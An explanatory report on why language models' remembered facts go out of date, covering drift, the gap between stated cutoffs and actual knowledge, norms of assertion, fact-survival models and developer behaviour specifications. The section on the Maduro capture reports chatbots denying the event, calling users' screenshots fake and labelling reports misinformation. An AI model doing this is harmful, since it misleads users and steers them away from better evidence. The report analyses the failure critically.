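# How AI agents should verify facts that change, and mark what they cannot verify

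## Why a language model's knowledge goes out of date

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the model's weights) until the predictions are good. The weights end up storing many of the facts in that text, so a finished model can say who wrote *Middlemarch* without looking anything up. In this report, a remembered fact is one that the model produces from its weights.

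A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has no training data, or none that is reliable. The model is released months later, and its knowledge becomes more out of date the longer people use it. For example, *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a stated cutoff of January 2025 and a release in May 2025. Its knowledge was four months out of date at release and would be sixteen months out of date a year later. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as web search) has the same gap, because it runs on a language model.

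Developers could keep training a model on fresh text, but Pęzik and colleagues say major updates are rare because retraining a large model is often impractical and new data can damage what the model learned before. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an example of this damage. The researchers trained one new fact into a model, then ten more. When they used repeated statements to train the later facts, the model answered questions about the first fact correctly less than 10% of the time. When they used varied examples, it answered correctly 44% to 48% of the time.

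Developers therefore work around the gap in two ways. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Many systems insert today's date there automatically and, as *Dating the Model* (2026) points out, without the user's knowledge. In Meta's Llama 3 models, the template puts the cutoff, December 2023, on the line just above the date, according to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026). A model can then work out how old its knowledge is. But the date doesn't supply the facts that have changed since the cutoff, and a model that can state the current year may still not treat it as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) put 351 different years into the system prompt of a small model trained to use such a line. When asked for the year, the model gave the right one in 94.6%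 of cases. They also had it complete phrases such as "In 2027 there", where a choice between "was" and "will" reveals which year the model treats as the present. That implied year matched the prompt in only 1.7% of cases. The best of the other models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 53.3%.

The other workaround is retrieval, which means fetching documents during a task, by web search or from a database, and answering from them. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions. Search helps less reliably on harder material. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested models on clinical guidelines that had changed between versions and found that adding search tools changed accuracy by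 between −3.15% and +14.14%. Retrieval also helps only if the agent uses it, and the agent may not recognize that a question depends on the date.

### A changing fact as a function of time

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, offer an exact way to describe a fact that changes. Take an entity *e* and a relation *r*, such as Pennsylvania and "head of government". Together they make up a fact, φ = (*e*, *r*). Its history is a list of holders *hᵢ*, each with a start date and an end date, and the periods do not overlap. The correct answer *a\** at time *t* is then:

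*a\**(φ, *t*) = *hᵢ* when *startᵢ* ≤ *t* < *endᵢ*

A validity interval is the period during which a statement is true. The statement "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" was true from January 2015 until January 2023, when Josh Shapiro took office. A statement's age does not matter within its interval, so this one was as accurate in 2022 as in 2015. It became false the day Shapiro took office, but its wording does not show whether it is still true.

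Yearly labels are too coarse for facts that change partway through a year. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), which uses 5,324 changing facts with yearly labels, lists Tottenham Hotspur's head coach as Mauricio Pochettino for 2014–2019, José Mourinho for 2020 and Antonio Conte for 2021–2023. Mourinho took over in November 2019, so the 2019 label is wrong for several weeks of that year. To avoid such errors, Elbadry and colleagues use start and end dates exact to the day.

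A fact φ has drifted for a model with cutoff τ if the correct answer today differs from the correct answer at the cutoff, written *a\**(φ, τ) ≠ *a\**(φ, *now*). Drift therefore depends on the model as well as on the world. Wolf's departure counts as drift for Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022, but not for a model with a cutoff in 2024. The definition works well for offices, owners and prices, which change at a specific moment. It works poorly for scientific consensus, and the researchers leave out gradual change. How long an answer stays correct also varies enormously from one kind of fact to another.

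### Four different errors

When asked who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 answered Wolf. That answer is a stale fact, a statement that used to be true but no longer is.

A fabricated fact was never true. When asked who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the same model answered Bilić. The coach was Jelavić, and the list of the club's coaches in the data does not include Bilić.

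A premature fact is one that someone has announced but that has not yet taken effect. Josh Shapiro was elected governor of Pennsylvania in November 2022 and took office the following January. For about ten weeks, "Shapiro is the governor" was false, even though his win had been widely reported. Laws and price changes are also often announced before they take effect.

The last kind of error is giving the right fact about the wrong entity, such as another state's governor or another country's rule. Pęzik and colleagues report a case that is partly of this kind. They asked Llama 3.1, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. Its answer cited less protective US workplace standards and contained no hedging, although 15 micrograms had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. The researchers treat the answer as outdated,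 but for a European worker it also used the wrong jurisdiction's standards.

Distinguishing these errors matters because a newer source does not fix all of them. It exposes a stale fact, but it may well be where a premature fact came from, and it does not help if it concerns the wrong country.

### How stale answers look from the inside

To study stale and fabricated answers, Elbadry and colleagues built a dataset of 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. The questions cover four relations (heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies) and the years 2010 to 2026. The correct answers come from a 27 April 2026 copy of Wikidata, a public database. The researchers asked six models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024 these questions, and compared each answer with the list of past and present holders of the role.

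On facts that had changed since the cutoff, the six models together gave 850 stale answers and 2,139 that matched no recorded holder. Fabrication was the more common failure in every model, though the 2,139 may include some real people attached to the wrong organisation, since the classification has no separate category for them. More than half of the stale answers (454) named someone who had already left by the model's cutoff, so they were out of date even by the standard of the model's own training data.

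The study mainly examined whether anything distinguishes a stale answer from a correct one. The obvious candidate is the model's uncertainty, which researchers often measure as entropy. Entropy is low when a model strongly favours one continuation and high when it spreads probability across many. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers on unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale answers and 2.93 for fabricated ones, but the overlap between stale and correct answers was large. A filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale answers, and 31% of them were more confident than the typical correct answer. Existing methods scored between 0.49 and 0.57 at detecting drift, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

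Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it begins its answer, did much better. The researchers trained one for each model on examples of changed and unchanged facts, and the probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on facts outside their training examples. A model cannot contain news from after its training, so the probe cannot be detecting the change itself. The researchers' follow-up tests suggest that it detects competition between several possible holders. The six models are also small, at 2 to 9 billion parameters, and whether the finding holds for the largest models is an open question. In practice, though, a confident tone is weak evidence that a remembered fact is still true.

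### Why the stated cutoff is a poor guide

To test whether models answer reliably up to their cutoff and fail only after it, Pęzik and colleagues wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have predicted. They put the questions to many models and looked for the dates at which the answers suddenly got worse.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Main drop in accuracy | Earlier, partial drop |
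|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | December 2024 | February 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | May 2024 | February 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | none |

Grok-4 behaves as one would hope. GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge drops off ten months before its stated cutoff, but it still answers most questions about later events instead of declining. Claude Sonnet 4 has only partial knowledge of the period from early 2023 to late 2024 and declined nearly half the questions about it, though the researchers acknowledge that some of those refusals may hide facts the model does have. Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

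The way developers collect text partly explains the mismatch. *Dated Data* (2024) traces it to web crawls whose contents do not match their labeled dates, and to difficulty removing duplicates.

The other part is that people go on writing about an event for years, so any collection of text has relatively little about the last months before its cutoff. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines a large set of facts drawn out of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The years in those facts peak at 2020 and decline steeply around the model's cutoff of June 2024. Guan and colleagues found a similar decline in medicine. Accuracy on current guidelines fell steadily with the year of the guideline, without a sudden drop at the cutoff, and they suggest that newer guidelines simply appear less often in training text. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) had predicted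 the reverse, that models would do worse on the distant past because the web holds more recent documents than old ones.

Thin coverage of a change can also lead a model to give the old answer even when its training data includes the new one. For example, years of pages name the previous governor and only a few name the new one. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes the term "temporal inertia" for this. *Set the Clock* (2024) found that Llama 2, with a cutoff in 2022, mostly answered from earlier knowledge, such as that of 2019. Further training shifted the model towards its most recent knowledge, which suggests that the weights already contained at least some of the newer answers when the model was giving older ones.

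*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that models tended to answer questions from forecasting sites more accurately when the questions had closed more than 20 months before the model's release than when they had closed within those 20 months. The researchers call this pattern nostalgia bias, and it was clearest for questions that closed 60 to 80 months before release. That range should not be used as a rule of thumb, because the models date from 2022 to 2024 and forecasting questions may have been easier in some years than in others. *TiEBe* (2025), which asks about notable world events, reports fairly stable accuracy for 2015 to 2022 and a marked drop only for 2023 to 2025. Most of the models tested have cutoffs in 2023, which suggests that accuracy drops around the cutoff rather than declining slowly in the years before it.

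Van Adrichem and colleagues showed that models fall back on older answers by asking for the latest instance of 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the Summer Olympics, the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize and the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom. They worded each question three ways and tested two sizes of OLMo2, an open model with a cutoff of December 2023. An answer counted as current if it was right for about 2023, so the training data could have covered it. The base models, which had only learned to continue text, gave the current answer 4% of the time, a real but older one 81% of the time, and an invented one 15% of the time. The instruction-tuned versions, which had further training on questions and answers, refused 54% of the prompts and invented answers to only 5%. The paper gives their share of current answers as 25%, but doesn't make clear whether that is out of all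 prompts or only those the models answered. The models were small, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones would surely score higher. Yet the verb-tense test in the same paper estimated the cutoffs of 13 base models to within about ten months on average, which suggests that a model's grammar can be nearly up to date even when the officeholders and prizewinners it names are years out of date.

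## When an old fact misleads

A stale fact would do little harm if the answer showed how old it was, but a plain present-tense sentence carries no date. The case against stating old facts as current runs as follows:

1. A plain present-tense statement tells the hearer that something is true now.
2. The model's memory supports only that it was true at some earlier time.
3. The hearer cannot see this gap.
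4. The hearer may act on the statement and lose by it.
5. The model should therefore check the statement, date it or withhold it.

The first four steps describe how things are and the fifth is about what a model ought to do, so the argument needs a premise that connects them. A good candidate is the maxim of quality from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Under this maxim, people in a conversation expect each other not to say what they believe to be false, and not to say what they lack adequate evidence for. A model that states a stale fact isn't lying, but it usually breaks the second rule by claiming more than its evidence supports.

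### Testing the premises

The present tense does not always refer to the present moment. "Dorothea marries Casaubon" is a correct account of *Middlemarch* in any year. But someone who asks what a train ticket costs wants today's price, and will take "It costs £40" to mean that. Denials cover more time than they seem to. "The minister has not resigned" is a claim about every day up to the moment of speaking, including those since the model's cutoff.

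The second premise is too strong. Many facts last, so an old fact is also some evidence about the present. If facts of a certain kind have a chance *c* of changing in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that such a fact is unchanged after *n* years is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. To take two invented rates, the chance that a fact is unchanged after two years is 98% if *c* is 1%, and 36% if *c* is 40%. How strongly memory supports a present-tense statement therefore depends on how long facts of that kind tend to last. The relevant *n* may also be larger than the number of years since the cutoff, because a remembered fact may already have been out of date then.

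Dated links to sources let the user see how old an answer's information is. When an agent answers from memory, the user has no dates to check and cannot tell whether the question needed no search or the product failed to run one.

The harm an outdated fact does depends on how it is used. An old price won't hurt someone who is just curious, but someone who plans a budget around it may lose a good deal of money. An agent may act on an outdated fact before anyone sees it, for example by entering last year's visa fee from memory in a payment form.

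### Four objections

An agent should say when an answer comes from memory and may be out of date, even though many users already know that chatbots have a cutoff. The major chatbots now answer from both memory and search, and users can't tell which one a particular answer came from just by knowing that a cutoff exists. They also can't tell how old the memory is, because the stated cutoff is a poor guide to that. The warning is unnecessary when a user has deliberately asked an offline model what it remembers, but most people who ask a question in the present tense have not done that.

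The objection that most facts persist is stronger, and it does narrow the rule. Nobody checks that Paris is still the capital of France before saying so, and a model shouldn't have to either. The harder cases are facts that probably have not changed but easily could have, such as who holds an office in the middle of a term. A resident of Harrisburg who says that Shapiro is governor has probably not looked it up that day, but she would have heard if he had resigned, so the absence of news is good evidence that he hasn't. A model receives no news after its cutoff whatever happens, so the lack of a recorded change in its training data is not evidence about the period since. The persistence of facts justifies an unqualified answer when changes of that kind are rare over the years in question, but not merely when the training data contains no change.

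Many products print a general warning beneath the conversation that the chatbot can make mistakes. This warning is no reason to narrow the rule, though some people cite it as one. It appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help a user decide which ones to check. A user who took it entirely seriously would look everything up and have little use for the chatbot.

The last objection, a fair one, is that constant qualification makes answers useless. If every sentence carried a date and a caveat, readers would soon learn to skip them, including the few that mattered. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one. But the rule rarely calls for a hedge. A fact that the model has checked needs none, the model can leave out a detail that nobody needs, and a date takes only three or four words.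 Still, the objection shows that the rule should apply only to remembered facts that could well have changed and that somebody might act on. A model should not flatly state such facts as true now.

### The stopped clock

An outdated fact can also lead to a true belief. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the correct time. The man's belief about the time is true, but Russell denied that it is knowledge. In Russell's next example, a man correctly believes that the surname of the British Prime Minister in 1906 began with a B. He believes this because he thinks the Prime Minister was Balfour, who had in fact resigned in December 1905 and been replaced by Campbell-Bannerman.

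Suppose a model learned in 2024 that a software subscription cost $20 a month. The seller raised the price to $25 in 2025 and cut it back to $20 in 2026. When a user asks for the price in 2026, the model answers "$20" from memory. The answer is right by luck, but the user never finds out and has more reason to trust the next price the model remembers. A year earlier, the same answer would have led the user to budget $5 a month too little. A test that scores only whether answers are right would give the lucky answer full marks, so a developer who trained a model on those scores would be rewarding it for answering from memory, which can fail when prices change.

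The case is harder if the price stayed at $20 throughout. The answer is then true for the same reason it was true in 2024, so the comparison with a stopped clock fits less well. Whether the model may still say "It costs $20" depends on how much support an assertion needs, and philosophers disagree about that.

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues that one should assert only what one knows. Part of his case is that high probability is not enough. If a lottery has very many tickets, a friend's ticket has almost certainly lost, but someone who has not seen the result should not flatly tell her so. Jennifer Lackey, in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), proposes a weaker standard. It must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and the speaker must assert it at least partly for that reason. In one of her examples, a teacher rejects evolution on religious grounds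 but teaches it because she recognizes that the evidence supports it. Lackey considers the assertion proper, although the teacher does not believe it and so cannot know it. This standard suits language models because one can apply it without settling whether a model believes anything.

Lackey's view allows the model to state the current price without qualification if prices of that kind rarely change. Williamson's view allows this only if the model's grounds amount to knowledge, and a high probability that the price is unchanged is not enough by itself. Both views rule out an unqualified answer about a price that changes often, and both allow "It cost $20 in 2024", which the model's memory supports. They therefore differ in fairly few cases, where a fact has probably but not certainly stayed the same.

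### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. "That didn't happen," ChatGPT replied. "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured." According to Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT then blamed the supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, also denied the capture. Claude and Google's chatbot could already answer correctly at that point.

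"Maduro has not been captured" was an unusual stale fact, true for his whole presidency until it became false that morning. Ordinary users ran into the same denials. The Spanish newspaper article *La IA falla con Venezuela* (Levante-EMV, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers did not change for much of the day, and that when some users offered screenshots of the news as proof, the chatbot told them the screenshots were fake.

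*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior", reasoning that a chatbot has only the information in its training data and that the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the Center concluded that the cutoff could not explain the difference. It blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and takes time, so chatbots do not search for every question, and the companies do not disclose how their systems choose.

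That reasoning is sound but limited, because it relies on a single repeated question. By 5 January the story had been widely reported for two days, and OpenAI could have changed something other than the model. Levante-EMV noticed that ChatGPT had stopped disputing the news about 24 hours after the attack. A separate test by Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, supports the idea that ChatGPT was inconsistent. In its comparison, published on 5 January, ChatGPT still treated the capture as speculative while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. Within about two days, ChatGPT had therefore denied the event, confirmed it and called it speculative, though the wording of Republic World's questions may explain some of the difference.

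Perplexity's failure had another explanation. Jesse Dwyer, a company spokesperson, told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The system therefore spent less computing power on it and may have used old data. CJR also counts this as a misrouted question.

The Tow Center concluded that these failures are a "product defect". Perplexity promises content from the web in real time, and OpenAI tells customers that ChatGPT will choose to search depending on what they ask. On this view, a company that advertises search as the way its answers stay current has sold something that did not work. *Wired* advises users to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past, but users cannot see the signals that would show when a search has failed to run, so they have to guess.

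The Tow Center has the stronger argument, but both sides concentrate on why the chatbots lacked the news. A cutoff explains why a model doesn't know about an event, but not why it says the event didn't happen. Even without searching, ChatGPT could have said that its information ended in 2024 and that it couldn't tell. It failed first by not searching, and again by denying the event when it only lacked information. Better decisions about when to search would make such denials rarer but wouldn't eliminate them, because some searches will always fail or find nothing.

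The same thing had happened about eighteen months before, when President Biden withdrew from the 2024 election. The Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* reports that most popular chatbots seemed unaware of the withdrawal in the hour after it happened. Almost all either said he had not withdrawn or declined to answer. The summary groups both responses as failures to keep up with the news, but a chatbot that declines to answer sends the user elsewhere, while one that denies the withdrawal may persuade the user to stop looking.

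### Why "as of late 2025" did not help

Perplexity's answer, that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", included a date and was true as of that date. If dating a statement is one of the three acceptable responses, why was this answer so bad?

The answer falsely stated, with no date, that there had been no US invasion resulting in Maduro's capture and that the United States had not apprehended him. CJR calls the answer technically accurate because of the date, but that is too generous, since the date applies to only one other clause.

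The user asked about an event in January 2026, and information that ends in late 2025 cannot show whether it took place. Perplexity answered "no" on the basis of that information, when the only reasonable conclusion was that it couldn't tell.

Grice's work helps explain why a reader would miss the warning. In one of his examples, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is vaguer than the question requires, so the listener infers that the speaker does not know the town. A date normally works in the same way. "In late 2025 he was president" suggests that the speaker cannot confirm he was still president in January. Perplexity's answer blocked that inference. It used the word "remains", described the premise of the question as lacking credible support, and suggested that any reports the user had seen came from misinformation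 or hypothetical scenarios. A reader who trusted it would have dismissed the newer and better evidence.

Adding a date to an outdated statement fixes it only if the date applies to the claim in doubt and the rest of the answer is consistent with it. An agent that cannot search should neither confirm nor deny events after its training cutoff.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. These documents cover honesty at length but give much less guidance on facts that change.

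Three sections of OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 apply to outdated facts. Under "Do not lie", a model must not mislead people, either by stating untruths or by deliberately leaving out something that would materially change their understanding. Under "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors", its factual claims must be accurate. If it is not confident enough, it should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it cannot give a confident answer, and it should omit uncertain details that are not essential. Under "Express uncertainty", it should convey doubt whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. OpenAI lists outdated information, due to the knowledge cutoff or quickly changing circumstances, among the causes of such doubt.

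Some of these provisions are easier to override than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness. The section on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, a weaker kind of default that context can also override. A user who plainly wants a short answer may therefore get fewer caveats, but the model still has to get its facts right.

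OpenAI's Model Spec uses the population of Paraguay as an example. It rejects an answer that gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as the population "currently", because the knowledge is probably out of date. It approves an answer based on a web search, which gives about 6.97 million as of 8 January 2025. The rejected answer resembles Perplexity's in that it includes a year but uses a single word to present the old figure as current. However, the example is a poor illustration of a stale fact. The two figures differ by 14%, far more than Paraguay's population grows in two or three years. Most of the difference must come from the sources, a national census and an estimate derived from United Nations data, so the newer figure may not be the better one.

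A second example seems to conflict with the first. A user asks for the roster of "the giants", and the model has stored that the user follows the San Francisco Giants baseball team. OpenAI accepts an answer that begins "As of August 2023" and lists players, with no search shown. The example is meant to show when a model may guess which team the user means. But rosters change constantly, and a developer who read both examples would not learn when a date is enough and when the model has to search.

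OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture belongs in the last category. This bears on the dispute between *Wired* and the Tow Center, because OpenAI says it publishes the Model Spec partly to help people tell a bug from a feature, and by the company's own standard the denial was a bug. OpenAI also says the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so the standard for the software around the model is less clear. If that software decides whether to search, the user could receive an old answer even if the model followed its instructions.

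One weakness of the ranking is that it depends on how answers turn out, so "$20" ranks first even though it is right only by luck, like a stopped clock. A model has to choose before the outcome is known, so it needs to estimate how likely the fact is to have changed. OpenAI does not provide a way to make that estimate.

Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes, to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. That last rule nearly covers Perplexity's "as of late 2025", but it concerns deliberate deception, and nothing suggests that Perplexity's answer was meant to deceive.

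Both companies tie the duty to the model's own belief or confidence, which is a poor test for stale facts. A model that "believes" Maduro is still in office can sincerely assert it, and under OpenAI's rule, a model that has no doubt has no reason to search or hedge. Yet Elbadry and colleagues found that stale answers are often confident. A better trigger would be the kind of fact and the time since the model's information was current, because a model can consider both even when it has no doubt about the answer.

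OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025, so the wording may have changed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update clarified how a model should treat false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a further update on 29 October 2026 that adjusted the default behaviours and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. The guidance on premises matters most for cases like Maduro's. When a user mentions an event that the model has no record of, the user may be mistaken or may have more recent information. A model cannot tell which from memory alone, so if it corrects the user anyway, it will sometimes correct someone who is right.

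## How long different kinds of fact stay true

To judge whether a remembered fact is still true, an agent needs to know how old its information is and how quickly that kind of fact changes. A country's capital can stay the same through many generations of models, but the price of software may change within a single generation.

### FreshQA's four categories

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 test questions grouped by how often their answers change. Never-changing answers, such as the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping, almost never change. Slow-changing answers, such as the number of models Tesla offers, typically change over several years. Fast-changing answers, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film, typically change within a year or less. The fourth group contains questions with a false premise, such as which round Novak Djokovic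 lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, which he missed because of his vaccination status. FreshQA excludes questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week, and gives every question a date for its next review.

Questions can also move between groups. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but it would become a fast-changing question if he remarried. A model with a 2024 cutoff would treat any question about Maduro's capture as having a false premise.

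A remembered answer can be wrong even when the question is classed as "never-changing". One question in that group asks whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. It did in 2023, and the answer will remain yes, but a model trained on text from 2022 would have learned that the answer was no.

### A simple survival formula

The categories do not show how the risk grows as information ages. The simplest model that does assumes that changes come at a constant average rate. If *m* is the mean time between changes, the chance that a fact survives for a time *t* is:

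*S*(*t*) = exp(−*t*/*m*)

This is the continuous version of (1 − *c*)ⁿ, the formula for yearly changes. The table applies it to three kinds of fact. The values of *m* are illustrative, not measured.

| Kind of fact | Mean time between changes | Chance of surviving 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a subscription | 6 months | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Holder of an office | 48 months | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
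| Location of a head office | 240 months | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

After ten months, a remembered price is probably wrong, but the officeholder an agent remembers is probably still in office. An agent that required a 90% chance that a fact was unchanged could rely on the price for about 19 days and on the officeholder for about five months. The right threshold depends partly on the resources a check requires.

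The agent must also allow for the chance that the model never had the fact right. If that chance is 10% for both facts, multiplying by 0.9 reduces the ten-month figures to 0.17 for the price and 0.73 for the officeholder. The 0.9 should be estimated separately for each kind of fact, because frequently changing facts leave more old answers in the training data for the model to confuse.

The time *t* runs from the date when the model's information was current, not from the stated cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge drops off ten months before its stated cutoff, so ten months after that cutoff, it belongs in the 20-month column.

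The product is slightly lower than the probability that the answer is correct, because some facts change back, like the subscription price that returned to $20 in the earlier example.

One way to estimate *m* is to use the dates when past changes took effect. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) did this with Wikidata in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* Wikidata's record of Cristiano Ronaldo's clubs has start dates in 2002, 2003, 2009 and 2018, so the gaps are one, six and nine years, with a mean of a little over five. The researchers pooled 20,756 such gaps from 5,000 footballers. Counting edits to the database would have been much easier but misleading. When they checked 200 changes to footballers' records by hand, only about 9% reflected real-world changes, and the rest were late additions and corrections.

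### Where a constant rate goes wrong

A constant rate ignores how long a fact has already been true, which makes it a poor fit for elected officials. Tom Wolf could not run for a third consecutive term as governor of Pennsylvania, so it was predictable in late March 2022 that he would be out of office ten months later. The formula gives him a 0.81 chance of still being governor then. It gives Josh Shapiro the same chance for the ten months from March 2023, when he had just begun a four-year term and was almost certain to stay. Laws that take effect on 1 January cause the same problem. For scheduled changes, an agent should check whether a known date falls between its information and today, and use the formula only for the remaining risk of an early change.

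Where nothing is scheduled, age may count in a fact's favour. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, fitted a more flexible curve:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*κ*)

Here *τ* sets the timescale and *κ* the shape. When *κ* is 1, the rate of change is constant. When it is below 1, facts become less likely to change the longer they last, and when it is above 1, they become more likely to change. Karhade tracked 11,157 statements through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and found fitted values of *κ* from 0.17 to 0.70. In simulated patient records, *κ* was also below 1 for nine of ten groups of facts. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on fixed schedules and which had a *κ* of 1.48.

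These results are weaker than they look. The Wikipedia data record edits to text, which don't necessarily reflect changes in the world. Mixing different kinds of fact also produces the same pattern. In a group of 100 prices and 100 officeholders from the table, about 9% change in the first month. After ten months, 19 prices and 81 officeholders remain unchanged, and only about 5% of those change in the following month. The group appears to become more stable with age, although each fact's chance of changing in a given month stays constant.

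Discounting all facts at one average rate is worse than ignoring time. In a test on artificial data, Karhade scored a search system on how well it ranked current facts among its top five results. The system scored 0.274 when it ignored time and 0.015 when it discounted every fact at the same rate. *Caching for the Future* (2026) also found that a single rate did worse than no model of time for the stored memories of AI agents, because it penalized lasting facts along with fleeting ones. In Karhade's test, the best version with separate rates for different kinds of fact scored 0.260, still slightly below the system that ignored time. The evidence against a single rate is therefore stronger than the evidence that separate rates are better than ignoring time.

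A constant rate accounts for sudden departures such as resignations and coups on average, across many officeholders, but it cannot identify which ones have left. Maduro had been president since 2013, so an estimate based on his record would have suggested he was probably still in office in January 2026. A user's question can change that estimate. Suppose an officeholder has a 0.81 chance of still being in place, and users are ten times as likely to ask about a removal if one has happened. Once a user asks about a removal, the chance falls to 0.30. The factor of ten is invented, but even with a much smaller one, an agent would be reckless to flatly deny the removal.

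Facts can also change together, so the formula can be right about each fact in a list but badly wrong about the list as a whole. Suppose an agent remembers ten ministers in one government, each with a 0.81 chance of still being in office. If ministers left independently, the chance that all ten were still there would be 0.12, and the chance that all ten had gone would be practically zero. If they left only when the government fell, those chances would be 0.81 and 0.19.

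Because such facts are linked, one check can also reveal several changes. An agent that looks up one minister and finds a new name should doubt the names it has for the other nine. *STALE* (2026), a test of agents' memories about their users, concerns this kind of inference, in which a new observation undermines older beliefs not explicitly connected to it.

### Predicting how long a fact lasts

Fitting a rate requires a history of changes, which an agent often won't have. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model to predict a fact's duration from a sentence stating it. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" has a duration of four years. They took the training examples from Wikidata and from news stories that mentioned durations, and tested the model on questions people had typed into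 a search engine. The model came within three years of the true duration for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. The model's mean error was still more than eight years.

Zhang and Choi then used the predictions to correct the confidence of a question-answering model trained on answers from 2018. Of the 322 test questions, 157 had a different answer by 2021. The model's accuracy fell from 36.0% on the 2018 answers to 17.4% on the 2021 ones, but its confidence did not fall to match. They multiplied its confidence in each answer by the predicted chance that the fact would last longer than the three-year gap, as in the price example. This reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 0.265 to 0.131, close to the 0.116 they got using the known list of changed answers.

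Much of this gain came from trusting every answer less. When the researchers lowered confidence by the same amount for all the questions, the difference fell to 0.180, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. The predictions did not make this model's confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though a second model improved slightly.

Zhang and Choi also ignored when a fact began, comparing its whole duration with the gap as if it had started on the day the model's training data ended. An official three years into a four-year term would therefore seem to have four years left. They acknowledge this limitation and note that typical durations can change, as when the record for the world's tallest building starts to be broken more often.

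### Judging volatility from the wording of a question

An agent usually starts with a question and no statistics, so it matters whether a model can tell from the wording alone that an answer is likely to change. At its simplest, this is a yes-or-no judgement. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions, most of them from real users of a chat assistant, and had linguists label each as evergreen (the answer stays the same) or mutable (it changes). They translated the questions to cover seven languages in all and asked 12 language models to make the same judgement.

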